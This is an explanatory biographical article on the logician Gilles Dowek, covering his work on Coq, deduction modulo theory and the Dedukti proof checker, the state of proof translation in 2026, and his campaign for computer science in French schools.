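# Gilles Dowek: logician, builder of proof systems and writer on digital ethics

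## Who was Gilles Dowek, and how did he become a logician?

Gilles Dowek (20 December 1966 – 21 July 2025) was a French logician and computer scientist who spent most of his career at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. He worked on machine-checked proof, studying how to write mathematics so exactly that a program can verify it and which logic such a program should use. Logicians know him mainly for deduction modulo theory, which makes computation part of a mathematical theory alongside its axioms, and for Dedukti, a language for carrying proofs from one checking program to another. He also reached a wider audience in France, where he campaigned from 2005 for computer science in schools, wrote popular books and sat on national committees for digital ethics. In *Tribute to Gilles Dowek*, which Thérèse Hardin and Olivier Hermant also signed, Dubois (2025) found his contributions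 hard to summarise in a few lines and mentioned type theory, quantum computation, aircraft safety and a high-school course.

Dowek came to logic through programming. At secondary school he wrote a program for Mastermind, the board game in which one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other works it out from the score given to each guess. The program won him the Philips science prize for young people in 1982 and took him to the European round in 1983, the year of his baccalauréat. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek* (2024), the fullest account of his career, the prize also got him into the laboratory of Gérard Huet, a logician and theoretical computer scientist at Inria, where he refined the program. Huet later supervised his doctorate.

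After two years of preparatory classes, Dowek entered École polytechnique, the elite engineering school near Paris, in 1985. He then took a master's degree in computer science at Université Paris 7. "My ambition was to become a researcher in a computer science laboratory," he told Université Paris-Saclay. For his research internship in 1987, he went back to Huet, whose team was building CONSTR, the ancestor of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

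### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant is a program in which a person writes a mathematical proof and the computer checks every step. Published proofs omit steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a computer can fill in only what it has been programmed to, so the proof must be written in a formal language with fixed rules. Huet's team used a type theory, a formal language in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type ℕ of natural numbers, and the function that doubles a natural number has the type ℕ → ℕ because it takes a natural number and returns one.

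This becomes logic when propositions are types too. The arrow in A → B then means "implies". A proof that A implies B gives a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So the proposition is the type A → B, and any function of that type is a proof of it. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard isomorphism. In the early history of Coq that the Rocq developers publish, Huet traces its use in proof checking to N. de Bruijn's Automath project, which he calls the first full-scale attempt to verify mathematics by machine.

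The smallest example is "A implies A". Its proof is the function

λx:A. x

which takes x, a proof of A, and returns x. (The λ only marks what follows it as the function's argument.) To check the proof, the program supposes that x has type A, looks at what the function returns, finds x again, and concludes that the function has type A → A. If somebody submits the same function as a proof of A → B, it still returns something of type A where the claim requires type B, and the program rejects it. Using an implication is just as mechanical. Given a function f of type A → B and a proof a of A, the expression f(a) has type B, which is the old rule that from "A implies B" and A one may infer B.

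"For every" works in a similar way. A proof that every number n has some property P is a function that takes n and returns a proof of P(n), so here the type of the result depends on the argument. The Calculus of Constructions, which Thierry Coquand presented in his thesis of January 1985, has functions of this kind and also allows statements about all propositions. One can state "for every proposition A, A implies A" and prove it with a function of two arguments, λA:Prop. λx:A. x, where Prop is the type of propositions. The calculus had no direct way to define things like the natural numbers, so users had to encode them as functions until Coquand and Christine Paulin-Mohring extended it in 1989.

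To spare users from writing long proofs as bare λ-expressions, the system has tactics, programs that build the expression piece by piece under the user's direction and sometimes search for the pieces automatically. Tactics are complicated and therefore prone to bugs, so starting with a version begun in September 1988, the team put the checker in a separate module that rechecks the whole expression after the tactics have finished. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker. In Inria's *Notes on the prehistory of Coq*, Coquand, Huet and Paulin-Mohring recall early users who saw a proof search end with QED, then silence, then an error message, because the tactics had skipped a consistency condition that only the final check enforced. The user still has to trust the checker and the logic it implements, and no checker can determine whether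 the theorem on the screen is the one the user meant to state.

### His part in Coq

Coq had already reached its fourth version when Dowek arrived in 1987. Coquand devised its calculus and wrote much of the proof search, and Huet wrote most of the original software. Paulin-Mohring developed the extraction of runnable programs from proofs and, with Coquand, the inductive definitions.

As an intern, Dowek worked on the program's "mathematical vernacular", the part that a mathematician would see. The team borrowed the term from Automath. Until then, users had worked by evaluating quoted expressions in the language the program was written in. From version 4.3, frozen at the end of November 1987, they could write definitions and proofs in a higher-level notation and keep them in files separate from the system's source code.

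Rocq's credits also list Dowek as the designer and implementer of the section mechanism. Mathematicians often open a chapter with "let G be a group" and then prove theorems that hold for every group without repeating the phrase. Sections let Rocq users do the same. Suppose a user opens a section, declares a proposition A and a hypothesis x that A holds, and records the trivial lemma A, with x as its proof. When the section closes, the hypothesis disappears, and the system turns the lemma into a function that takes A and x as arguments. The lemma now states that "for every proposition A, A implies A", and its proof is the two-argument proof given above. Real sections contain dozens of hypotheses and lemmas that depend on one another. Huet reworked the closing operation in 1988 to handle these dependencies, so the finished mechanism, too, was the work of more than one person.

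In the spring of 1989 the team wrote its first user guides. Huet wrote a short general guide, Coquand wrote one on the tactics, and Dowek wrote *A Vernacular Syllabus*. The system did not get the name Coq until the end of that year, with version 5.1.

By then Dowek had begun his doctorate, which he defended at Paris 7 in 1991 under the title *Démonstration automatique dans le calcul des constructions* ("Automated proof in the Calculus of Constructions"). If propositions are types, then looking for a proof means looking for an expression of a given type. Checking a candidate, such as λx:A. x for the proposition A → A, is routine. Finding one is much harder, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one exists. According to Université Paris-Saclay, the thesis dealt with algorithms for checking proofs and for constructing them automatically in certain cases. With this work Dowek moved from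 the notation in which people write proofs to the underlying logic, which he continued to work on.

He returned to the software once more, with Hugo Herbelin, one of its early users. They wrote a new proof engine for an experimental version, 5.9. The engine could handle existential variables, which are placeholders for objects that a proof needs but the user has not yet found. Version 5.10 was released with an architecture by Chetan Murthy, another member of the team.

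### Posts, from Inria to ENS Paris-Saclay

After his thesis, Dowek held postdoctoral positions in the United States, first at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Computational Logic Inc., a company specialising in formal proof. He joined Inria as a researcher in 1993. Université Paris-Saclay and ENS Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek, awarded the 2023 and 2024 medals* both place him in Huet's old project, Formel, on his return. But Coquand, Huet and Paulin-Mohring recall that Formel ended in 1990 and split into a team for programming languages and a team for Coq. Dowek's work with Herbelin suggests that he was with the Coq team, whatever it was called.

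In these years he was struck by how many proof systems existed and how little they had in common. He told Université Paris-Saclay that small teams scattered around the world were "competing with each other", and he did not think this was the best way to organise research. His 1999 thesis for the habilitation, the French qualification above the doctorate, introduced deduction modulo theory, and Dedukti grew out of it.

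From 2002 to 2010 he was professor of computer science at École polytechnique. He was also a consultant to the National Institute of Aerospace, at NASA's Langley research centre in Virginia. There he helped develop ACCoRD, a system for detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft in flight, and helped prove it correct.

Sources differ on when Dowek founded his own team, Deducteam. *In Memoriam Gilles Dowek*, a memorial from CADE, the main conference on automated deduction, says he created it in 2010 and led it until 2024. The archive of the Deducteam seminar starts in 2011, which is consistent with that date. Université Paris-Saclay says the team started "a few years" after 1993, which must be loose wording if CADE is right.

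In 2015 Dowek began teaching at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay. English-language pages variously call him an associate professor, adjunct professor, lecturer or professor there, but his own web page, *Gilles Dowek*, uses the French title *professeur attaché*. In its tribute, ENS Paris-Saclay described the holder of such a post as a high-level researcher fully committed to training students through research. "Associate professor" gives the wrong idea of his seniority, because he was still employed by Inria, where he was a director of research.

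The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Gilles Dowek* lists eleven doctoral students, from César Muñoz in 1997 to Emilie Grienenberger in 2025. It omits Mathieu Boespflug, who wrote the first Dedukti checker and whom Blanqui, in *Gilles Dowek (1966-2025)*, counts among Dowek's students. De Paiva (2025), in *Gilles Dowek (1966-2025)*, forwarded the death notice to category theorists. In reply, Chaitanya Leena Subramaniam, a former summer intern in Deducteam, recalled that a recommendation from Dowek had been instrumental in getting a doctoral grant. Dowek died of cancer on 21 July 2025, at the age of 58.

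### Honours and memorials

Most of the prizes he won as an adult were for explaining or reflecting on his subject. In 2000 the Société mathématique de France, the French mathematical society, gave him its Prix d'Alembert des lycéens, named for secondary-school pupils. The society had announced these prizes, in addition to its usual d'Alembert prize, for lectures that presented "living" mathematics (SMF, 2000). In 2007 the Académie française awarded him its Grand prix de philosophie for *Les métamorphoses du calcul*, a book on the place of computation in mathematics. That December, Pierre Lescanne asked him in an interview whether he had given up computer science to become a philosopher. Dowek said he had not, and that a computer scientist could write a book on the philosophy of science without changing trades. The bulletin of the French computer science society later reprinted the interview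 in *Mémoire vive* (Lescanne, 2025). In 2018 the Hauts-de-Seine département gave its prize La science se livre to *Le temps des algorithmes*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul.

In 2023, Dowek won the Grand Prix that Inria and the Académie des sciences award jointly, worth 25,000 euros, for his work in logic. The citation in Académie des sciences (2023) is for Dedukti and the sharing of proofs between systems, and it describes the aim as reconciling the new rigour of machine-checked mathematics with the universality of truth. A year later, the Académie gave him its medal for history of science and epistemology. His laboratory, LMF, reproduced the citation in *Gilles Dowek receives French Academy of Sciences Award*. It names his work on computation and mathematical truth, on formal languages and their connection to writing, and on an ethics of computer science. In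 SIF's *Le temps d’un au revoir* (2025), his colleagues at the computer science society recalled that people were already betting on what the Académie would give him in 2025.

The society's 2026 congress was dedicated to him. The research network EuroProofNet, whose work on exchanging proofs relies heavily on Dedukti, had already dedicated its final symposium, held at Orsay in September 2025, to his memory. The laboratory, LMF, then announced a *Colloquium in memory of Gilles Dowek* at ENS Paris-Saclay for 19 June 2026, to bring together colleagues, collaborators and former students and to cover his work in computer science, logic, philosophy and education.

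A workshop in Lisbon on 18 July 2026 was more technical. Its programme, in the Federated Logic Conference's *2nd CFP* (call for participation), opened with Frank Pfenning of Carnegie Mellon on the normative power of logical frameworks. Several later talks covered deduction modulo theory, and Alejandro Díaz-Caro spoke on the challenge that quantum computing poses to logic. Muñoz, Dowek's student from 1997, had a talk called "You Cannot Go Slower Than Your Speed". Nachum Dershowitz had the last talk, on Dowek's children's book about the foundations of computing.

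## What did he add to logic and to proof systems?

Dowek's main contribution to logic is deduction modulo theory, which builds calculation into proofs. In ordinary first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "implies" and "for every", a theory such as arithmetic is a list of axioms. To prove 2 × 2 = 4, which a mathematician would simply calculate, a program must derive each stage from the axioms by the same kind of reasoning it would use on a hard theorem. This makes automated proof search harder, since every extra step is another point at which the search can branch. Dowek, Thérèse Hardin and Claude Kirchner therefore replaced some of the axioms with computation rules, which a program applies mechanically and leaves out of the proof.

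### Calculating instead of proving

Dowek (2023), in *Automated theorem proving in first-order logic modulo*, illustrates the idea with a proof that 4 is even. (The date is that of the online copy; the paper comes from the theory's early years.) The theory has four rules, in which S(x) is the number after x:

0 + y → y

S(x) + y → S(x + y)

0 × y → 0

S(x) × y → x × y + y

The arrow now marks computation, and implication is written "implies". To show that 4 is even, one must find an x with 2 × x = 4, and x = 2 works. Since 2 is S(S(0)), the last rule turns 2 × 2 into 1 × 2 + 2 and then into (0 × 2 + 2) + 2. The third and first rules reduce this to 2 + 2, and three uses of the addition rules give 4. With axioms, each of these seven steps would need its own inference. In deduction modulo, the proof starts from the fact that everything equals itself, so 4 = 4. Up to computation, this is the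 same as 2 × 2 = 4, so some x satisfies 2 × x = 4. The proof omits the seven steps, which anyone can redo to check the result.

The rules define a congruence, written ≡, which holds between two propositions when computation makes them the same. Every inference can then treat congruent propositions as interchangeable. In ordinary logic, B follows from "A implies B" and A, and in deduction modulo it also follows from "A′ implies B" and A whenever A ≡ A′.

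*What is a Theory?* (Dowek 2023, first published in 2002) shows why the direction of the rules matters, using a theory with the axioms a = b and b = c. With the rules a → b and c → b, both a and c compute to b, so a = c holds by calculation alone. The proposition a = d computes to b = d, whose two sides differ and cannot change further, so a program can conclude at once that a = d has no proof. With the rules b → a and b → c, neither a nor c can change further, so calculation alone cannot show that a = c. This second set of rules is not confluent, which means that the order in which one applies them can affect the outcome.

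Earlier provers had already built equations between terms into their search. Dowek, Hardin and Kirchner went further and let a rule turn one proposition into a proposition of a different shape. For example, in number systems where a product is zero only if one of its factors is, they could take the rule

x × y = 0 → (x = 0 or y = 0)

The claim "a × a = 0 implies a = 0" then computes to "(a = 0 or a = 0) implies a = 0", which is true by logic alone.

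Rules of this kind need a new search method. Take the claim that there is a y such that "a × a = y implies a = y", which is true for y = 0. A standard resolution prover assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The assumption gives two statements, a × a = Y and a ≠ Z, where Y and Z can be anything. These can't be matched with each other, so the search stops. The three logicians' method, resolution modulo, also looks for values that would allow a computation rule to apply. Setting Y to 0 triggers the rule above, which yields a = 0, and this contradicts a ≠ Z when Z is 0.

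This improves the form of proofs and reduces the work of finding them, but it doesn't make new theorems available. The three proved that for every congruence, an ordinary list of axioms proves exactly the same propositions. Dowek gives an artificial but clear example, a chain of n equivalences in which P₁ holds exactly when Q₂ or P₂ does, P₂ exactly when Q₃ or P₃ does, and so on, with every Q and the last P false. To refute P₁ from axioms, a resolution prover starts with 4n + 2 clauses and must choose which to combine. With the equivalences as rules, P₁ computes to "false or false or … or false", with no choices to make.

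Equivalences are easy to turn into rewrite rules, but one-way implications are not. Every equilateral triangle is isosceles, but if a rule rewrote "equilateral" to "isosceles", someone could prove a triangle equilateral just by proving it isosceles. Dowek solved this with polarized deduction modulo, where such a rule applies to assumptions but not to what has to be proved. According to his survey of the field, *Deduction modulo theory* (Dowek, 2015), logicians by then knew how to turn any consistent set of axioms into polarized rules that are equivalent in classical logic.

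### Proofs that never become direct

Computation rules can also do damage. Consider the rule

P → (P implies Q)

which makes P behave like the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Q". Suppose x is a proof of P. By the rule, x is also a proof of "P implies Q", so one can apply x to itself and get a proof of Q. The function f = λx:P. x(x) therefore proves "P implies Q". By the rule again, f also proves P. So f(f) proves Q, whatever Q may be.

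This proof cannot be simplified into one without cuts. A cut is a detour in which a proof establishes something general and immediately applies it to a particular case. For example, someone might prove "A implies B" by assuming A, then immediately apply the result to a proof of A. To eliminate the cut, one replaces each use of the assumption A with the proof of A. Here that means substituting f for x in x(x), which gives f(f) again, so the simplification never ends. Q has no direct proof.

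Logicians care about cut elimination, the property that every provable proposition has a proof without detours, or cut-free proof, because such proofs are informative. In constructive logic, a cut-free proof of "A or B" from no axioms contains a proof of A or a proof of B, and a cut-free proof that something exists contains an example. There is no cut-free proof of a contradiction, so cut elimination also shows that the theory is consistent. These guarantees can fail when a theory has axioms. If "A or B" is an axiom, citing it is a cut-free proof that contains no proof of either A or B.

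Dowek (2023) explains in *On the convergence of reduction-based and model-based methods in proof theory* that logicians had defined a special kind of cut for each theory, such as one for induction in arithmetic, and proved the cut-elimination theorem again each time. A single definition of a cut works for all theories that consist only of computation rules. Whether cuts can always be eliminated still depends on the rules, and no algorithm can decide this in general.

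With Benjamin Werner, Dowek found a sufficient condition for the simplification of every proof to end. The condition is that each proposition can be assigned a reducibility candidate, a kind of set introduced by Jean-Yves Girard that contains only proofs whose simplification always ends. The set for "A implies B" must be built from the sets for A and B in a fixed way, and propositions that compute to each other must have the same set. Every proof then belongs to the set for its proposition, so its simplification ends and leaves a cut-free proof.

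For the rule P → (Q implies R), any suitable sets for Q and R determine the set for P. For P → (P implies Q), the set for P would have to be determined by itself, and no assignment works. Dowek and Werner's method covers simple type theory, the logic behind the HOL family of proof assistants, but it cannot cover the obvious rules for Zermelo's set theory. If C is the set of members of a that do not belong to themselves, then "C ∈ C" computes to "C ∈ a and not C ∈ C", which contains the original proposition, so the computation never ends. The theory has a proof that C is not in a, but no cut-free proof.

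Both of these failures involve rules that never stop computing. Dowek and Werner at first conjectured, wrongly, that cut elimination holds whenever the rules are confluent and always terminate. The 2015 survey reports a similar counterexample in which the rules do terminate. Cut elimination matters in practice because resolution modulo finds every theorem of a theory exactly when the theory has cut elimination. Under the rule P → (P implies Q), for example, it cannot find the proof of Q. Dowek later replaced the sets of proofs with a more general condition, super-consistency, which requires a model in every structure of truth values of a certain kind. Super-consistency guarantees that simplification ends, but in 2015 he still did not know whether every theory in which simplification ends is super-consistent.

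### Dedukti, a common language for proofs

The early work kept proofs and mathematical objects in separate languages. In 2007, Dowek and his student Denis Cousineau brought computation rules into a language where proofs are functions, as they are in Rocq. They started from the λΠ-calculus, one of the simplest type theories in which a type can depend on a value, and added rules chosen by the user. They proved that the resulting system can express every functional pure type system, a large family that includes the Calculus of Constructions.

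This is surprising, because the λΠ-calculus does not allow statements about all types, and the Calculus of Constructions does. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026) explain how the encoding works in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*. Each proposition becomes a code, an ordinary object that one can quantify over. A function, here called prf, takes the code to the type of the proposition's proofs. A computation rule turns prf(A implies B) into the type of functions from prf(A) to prf(B). "For every proposition A, A implies A" then has the proof λA:Prop. λx:prf(A). x, which is almost the same expression as in Rocq. Cousineau and Dowek also proved that the encoding adds no theorems to the original system, provided computation in it terminates.

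Dedukti (Esperanto for "to deduce") is the program that checks proofs in this language. It has no fixed theory, so users can change the logic by changing its rules. After Boespflug's first version, Ronan Saillard designed a new implementation between 2012 and 2015, according to *Dedukti* (2023), the team's description of the system. Lambdapi, a later program, adds tactics and lets users leave out arguments that it can infer.

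An early large test used 12,876 statements that companies needed to prove about their software, collected by the French research project BWare. Zenon Modulo, an automated prover that uses deduction modulo, proved 10,340 of them, and Dedukti accepted every one of those proofs (Cauderlier and Halmagrand, 2015, *Checking Zenon Modulo Proofs in Dedukti*). Users then need to trust the small checker and the translation of the problem instead of the whole prover.

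Dowek's larger aim was to move proofs between systems. Translating directly between n proof assistants takes n × (n − 1) translators, so ten systems need ninety. With a common language in the middle, each system needs one translator in and one out, so ten systems need twenty. The reduction is less useful in practice because a proof can't always be translated into a system that lacks a principle it uses. Somebody has to find out whether the proof really needs that principle.

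An arithmetic library from Matita, a proof assistant with a logic close to Rocq's, shows how this works. It contains a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which states that for a prime p and any whole number a, p divides aᵖ − a. A tool called Krajono translated the library into Dedukti. Dowek's collaborator Thiré then showed that the proofs did not need most of Matita's logic. He removed the types that depend on values and the hierarchy of universes (types whose members are types), and replaced general inductive definitions with plain induction on the natural numbers. The resulting proofs fitted into a weak, constructive form of simple type theory.

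From there the library was exported to HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and Rocq. Dowek reported in *Analyzing Individual Proofs as the Basis of Interoperability between Proof Systems* (2017) that it takes up 1.5 megabytes and that Dedukti checks it in a few milliseconds. The exercise also confirmed logicians' expectation that Fermat's little theorem holds in such a weak theory. Neither the Matita proof nor the one in HOL Light, which uses stronger principles, had established this.

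Thiré's *Sharing a Library between Proof Assistants* (2018) describes the translation to Rocq as easy, because Rocq's logic contains the weak theory. The three HOL systems needed more work but could share one format, OpenTheory. The prover PVS remained a challenge because it stores only the tactics that produce a proof, so each logical step would have to be translated into a series of commands. Dowek and Thiré developed Logipedia, an online encyclopedia that offers the same proof in the languages of several systems.

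### Where proof translation stands in 2026

Translators into Dedukti now exist for Rocq, Matita, Agda, PVS, HOL Light and OpenTheory, though several cover only part of their source language. The first Rocq translator merged all of Rocq's universes into one, which makes the logic inconsistent, so a successful check in that encoding guaranteed little.

Lean, which has one of the richest mathematical libraries, is the newest addition. It treats any two proofs of the same proposition as identical, which ordinary computation rules cannot express directly. Blanqui and Vaishnav therefore translate Lean in two stages. First, a program called Lean4Less replaces each hidden use of this principle with an explicit step, justified by a proved equality. The result, written in a simpler version of Lean's language, is then translated into Dedukti. They proved that this second stage turns every correct expression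 in the simpler language into a correct Dedukti one, assuming two properties that nobody has yet established for the whole of Lean's type theory. Their prototype handles test files and small mathematical libraries, but it needs more work on Lean's built-in arithmetic for large numbers before it can handle larger libraries.

Automated provers raise a different problem because they usually print only an outline of a proof, with many details missing. In *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic*, Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen (2026) extended one such prover, Leo-III, to write its proofs for Lambdapi. The extended version produced proofs for 1,784 problems and could justify 28,512 of their 35,578 steps, or about 80 per cent. Lambdapi accepted all the files, but they may still have gaps because the prototype enters the remaining steps as assumptions. The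 prototype covers 13 of the 18 core rules of Leo-III's logic. The work also exposed several bugs in Leo-III, including one that could have led to invalid proof steps.

Another approach is to have a language model translate the proof directly, without a common language. Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *ITPEVAL*, tested five models on translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, and had the receiving system check every answer. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable file for 29.1 per cent of the translations of statements and 10.5 per cent of the translations of full proofs. It translated 29.7 per cent of the proofs in self-contained files, but only 5.2 per cent of those in files from real libraries. These figures probably understate what the approach can do now, because each model had only one attempt, with no chance to correct errors the checker reported, and stronger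 models have appeared since.

Acceptance by the checker is also weaker evidence here than in Dedukti, because a model can write a well-formed statement that means something different from the original. Across all five models, Lean accepted 322 translated statements of competition problems. Wu and colleagues tried to prove each one equivalent to a reference version and succeeded for 174, or 54 per cent. Their automatic method misses some equivalences, so the other 148 are not all mistranslations, but a user could not tell which ones are. With Dedukti, the translator follows fixed rules, so one theorem about those rules can cover every statement.

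Neither route has solved the problem of mismatched libraries. Two systems may define the same concept differently or give it different names, and a translated theorem is of little use if it is about a second copy of the natural numbers that nothing else in the library uses. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch caused more failures than differences between the underlying logics did. Thiré ended his 2018 paper hoping that people would agree on standard names, definitions and statements, starting with arithmetic.

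### Other research

In the 1990s, Dowek also proved that third-order matching is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a solution exists. In a matching problem, a program receives two expressions, one of which contains unknown functions, and must find functions that make the two equal, for instance to see whether a general lemma applies to the case at hand. In third-order matching, the unknown functions may themselves take functions as arguments. According to CADE, he worked from 2004 until his death on linear and quantum λ-calculi, which adapt the λ-notation for functions to quantum computation. His aircraft-conflict work at NASA Langley ran from 2001 to 2012. Its main product was ACCoRD, which his web page spells out as Airborne Coordinated Conflict Resolution and Detection.

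## Why did he want computer science taught to everyone, and how did he teach it?

In March 2005, when French schools hardly taught computing as a subject, Dowek gave a talk at the Académie des sciences on what computing they should teach. Lycées, the upper secondary schools for ages 15 to 18, had offered a computing option in the 1980s, but the ministry abolished it in 1992 and, after a revival, again in 1998. Dowek wanted every lycée pupil to be able to write a program by the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam.

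In *Quelle informatique enseigner au lycée*, the printed version of the talk, Dowek traced many of the misunderstandings to the word *informatique*. In French it can mean knowing how to use a computer, how to write a program, or the science of computation. He compared this to a language with a single expression for driving a steam locomotive, building one and knowing thermodynamics. He matched each meaning to a stage of education. Children would learn to use the tools in primary school and at collège, the middle school for ages 11 to 15. Lycée students would learn how the tools work and how to program, and university students would learn the full science.

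He thought programming would benefit pupils whatever career they chose. A program is a project, and pupils have to learn how much to attempt. In his workshops for teenagers, some expected their programs to beat the world chess champion after a few days' work, while others aimed too low for fear of failing. Programming also shows pupils why rigour matters. When a teacher marks down a careless proof, the pupil may think the rule arbitrary, but a computer rejects a faulty program whoever wrote it. Even a program that is 99 per cent right can give a completely wrong result. Dowek noted that the university at Chambéry had used proof-checking software to teach undergraduates logic in the same way, though he thought it too early to try this in lycées.

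His other main argument was about citizenship. At a 2008 education fair he compared teaching computing to teaching biology, which helps everyone understand living things and only secondarily trains future biologists. According to Baudé's *Hommage à Gilles Dowek*, he said computing lessons should give pupils the freedom to act, to be "subject rather than object". In 2005 he had argued that people who knew nothing about computers either trusted them too much or feared them without reason, and could not debate matters such as software patents. He also used economic arguments, and opened *Quel rôle pour l'école dans le développement de l'économie devenue numérique* (Dowek, 2013) with them, but in 2005 he had put pupils' own development ahead of the job market.

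### The four concepts

Dowek described what such a course should contain in *Les quatre concepts de l'informatique*, a 2011 conference paper. He found that four concepts covered computer science: algorithm, machine, language and information. He reached them by listing what there is in the field, because he thought the common definitions of it, as the science of algorithms or as a branch of electronics, each left something out.

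An algorithm is a systematic way of solving a problem. Accountants were using algorithms in 2500 BC. A cook who makes an apple tart from habit is also following an algorithm, but it is comparable to a program only once someone puts it into words. Algorithms can work on eggs and flour as well as on numbers, and they can use chance. For example, if two people phone each other at the same moment, both reach voicemail. If both wait the same time before trying again, they fail again, but if each waits for a random time, they will almost certainly get through.

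For Dowek, a machine is any physical system with an agreed way of putting data in and reading a result out. A falling ball, for example, computes the square of a time t, up to a fixed factor, if t is the input and the distance fallen is the output. Swapping the input and output gives a square root. Unlike the ball, a computer can run any algorithm on symbolic data, given the right program. It still obeys physical laws, so erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Networks count as machines too, so this concept includes the problem of dividing a computation among distant computers.

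People need a formal language to specify which algorithm a computer should run. They learn such a language by first learning its grammar, whereas a child uses the imperfect tense long before hearing its name. Formal languages include programming languages, but also languages for querying databases and for stating what a program should do.

Information is data in symbolic form. A grid of black and white squares turns a picture into a string of 0s and 1s, and the same methods can shorten or encrypt such a string whether it represents a picture or a sound. Suppose a string consists of pairs of digits and 10 is by far the most common pair. One can shorten the string by replacing 10 with 0, 00 with 10, 01 with 110 and 11 with 111. The ten digits 10 10 10 00 10 then become the six digits 0 0 0 10 0, from which a reader can recover the original. Information also covers archiving, where a computer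 stores data without transforming it.

The concepts depend on one another. Because we want machines to run algorithms, we write the algorithms in formal languages and the data as information. Dowek therefore objected to building a course on only one concept. In 2009, when the ministry was adding algorithms to the mathematics syllabus, he warned mathematics teachers that leaving computing to them would reduce it to algorithms and languages. Jean-Pierre Archambault, president of the teachers' association EPI, added that many algorithms, such as those that route messages through a network, do not work on mathematical objects. Dowek also thought that a course starting from everyday uses risked repeating what pupils already knew.

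At a 2008 meeting where Dowek presented a lycée syllabus, the computer scientist Maurice Nivat divided the subject differently, into algorithms, programming and the theory of information, with no separate place for machines. Delmas-Rigoutsos, in *Proposition de structuration historique des concepts de la pensée informatique*, considers any such division legitimate in itself and judges it by its purpose, which for Dowek was teaching at the lycée. But Dowek thought the four concepts fitted together like the pieces of a puzzle, and that the discovery of this fit had few parallels in history.

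The list has lasted, at least as a teaching plan. Fondation La main à la pâte, which promotes science in schools, organised a computing guide around it, and Vincent (2025), in *Informatique*, still used it as the starting point for a national training session. In *Didactique de l'informatique*, a course for future teachers at Université Grenoble Alpes, students pick any object from computing and find all four concepts in it. They also consider how the official syllabus reflects Dowek's arguments.

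### The case for learning by use

Since 2001 the ministry had instead relied on the B2i, a certificate of computing skills that pupils were supposed to learn by using computers in their other subjects. Supporters of this approach did not think computing needed its own lessons. They could point out that every subject now used computers and that pupils had grown up with the internet.

In *Pour un enseignement de l'informatique dans le secondaire* (2009), Archambault and Dowek argued against it. By Archambault's figures, only about a quarter of collège pupils had obtained even part of the certificate in 2006. When the ministry made it compulsory for the collège leaving exam in 2008, schools awarded it en masse so that nobody would fail. Familiarity with the internet had not helped much either. In a study of a school near Paris, one 14- or 15-year-old believed that a household needed several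 internet subscriptions to reach all the pages, because each provider's search engine listed different ones.

Dowek called learning by use an attractive idea that did not work, and offered as evidence the students who reached the grandes écoles, France's most selective colleges. Half of those entering École polytechnique, he told the mathematics teachers, could not write an algorithm to find the largest number in a table. (One keeps the first number, compares it with each of the others in turn, and switches whenever a larger one turns up.)

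This is good evidence that even very able pupils were not picking up programming on their own. It is weaker evidence against learning by use, because the B2i did not set out to teach programming and schools had applied it badly. Archambault's better argument was that nobody was responsible for teaching the ideas in a sensible order. He asked his audience to imagine leaving the French perfect tense and subjunctive to teachers of other subjects, who would cover them as the need arose, on the grounds that they teach in French.

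### From a working group to a school subject

In 2007 Dowek joined a working group on computing in schools, run by EPI and a federation of computing societies. An adviser to Xavier Darcos, the education minister, had asked the group for a lycée syllabus, and it delivered one in March 2008. That September, Dowek and Archambault met Jean-Paul de Gaudemar, who was leading the reform of the lycée. He asked them to outline a 54-hour introductory module. Darcos announced a module called "Computing and digital society" in October, but the government postponed the whole reform in December.

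In March 2010 Dowek, Archambault, Nivat and Gérard Berry, a computer scientist at the Collège de France, met advisers to the next minister, Luc Chatel. By then the ministry had agreed to a course called ISN (computing and digital sciences), and most of the meeting was about training people to teach it. Dowek sat on the expert group that proposed the syllabus, which the ministry published on 13 October 2011. Teaching began in autumn 2012. ISN was an option of two hours a week in the final year of the science stream, so computing was still far from being taught to everyone.

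Dowek later wanted pupils to start earlier than he had proposed in 2005. In 2011 he, Archambault and Serge Abiteboul told school inspectors that all pupils should learn computer science from primary school. The three were also in the group behind the report of the Académie des sciences (2013), whose title said it was urgent to wait no longer. The report covered primary and secondary schools and teacher training. In 2015 the ministry decided to bring computing back into the school curriculum on a large scale. Berry (2019), in *L’éducation à l’informatique*, dates the changes in primary schools and collèges to 2015–2017.

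The lycée reform of 2019 went further. All pupils in seconde, the first year, now take SNT (digital sciences and technology) for an hour and a half a week. In the two later years they can choose NSI (digital and computer sciences) as a speciality, with four hours a week in première and six in terminale. NSI offers five times as much teaching as ISN did. In *Penser l’enseignement de l’informatique dans le contexte du nouveau lycée*, Dowek (2018) called the reform a huge advance. He said a school subject needs pupils, a syllabus, hours and teachers, and that the reform supplied all but the teachers.

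From 2023 he sat on the Conseil supérieur des programmes, the council that drafts school curricula for the minister. He did not bring about any of these changes alone. Baudé, who was in the working group with him, describes years of joint drafting and lobbying, and recalls that Dowek liked to work that way.

### Fewer pupils, more hours

In autumn 2025, 15,055 pupils were taking NSI in terminale, 11.8 per cent fewer than the year before, according to *NSI au lycée général* (2026), an analysis by the Société informatique de France, the French computer science society. The ministry's statisticians Leduc and Miconnet (2026) report in *Les choix d’enseignements de spécialité et d’enseignements optionnels à la rentrée 2025* that the share of terminale pupils taking NSI fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent.

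The old ISN option had more than 23,000 pupils in 2017, so the society reports a fall of over a third. The fall is smaller if measured from 2019, when ISN had about 19,000 pupils (Société informatique de France, 2023). But ISN pupils had only two hours a week. Multiplying pupils by weekly hours gives about 46,000 for ISN in 2017 and about 230,000 for NSI in 2025, across its two years. The reform gave a small group France's first serious computer science course at this level, but it did not extend the subject to all pupils.

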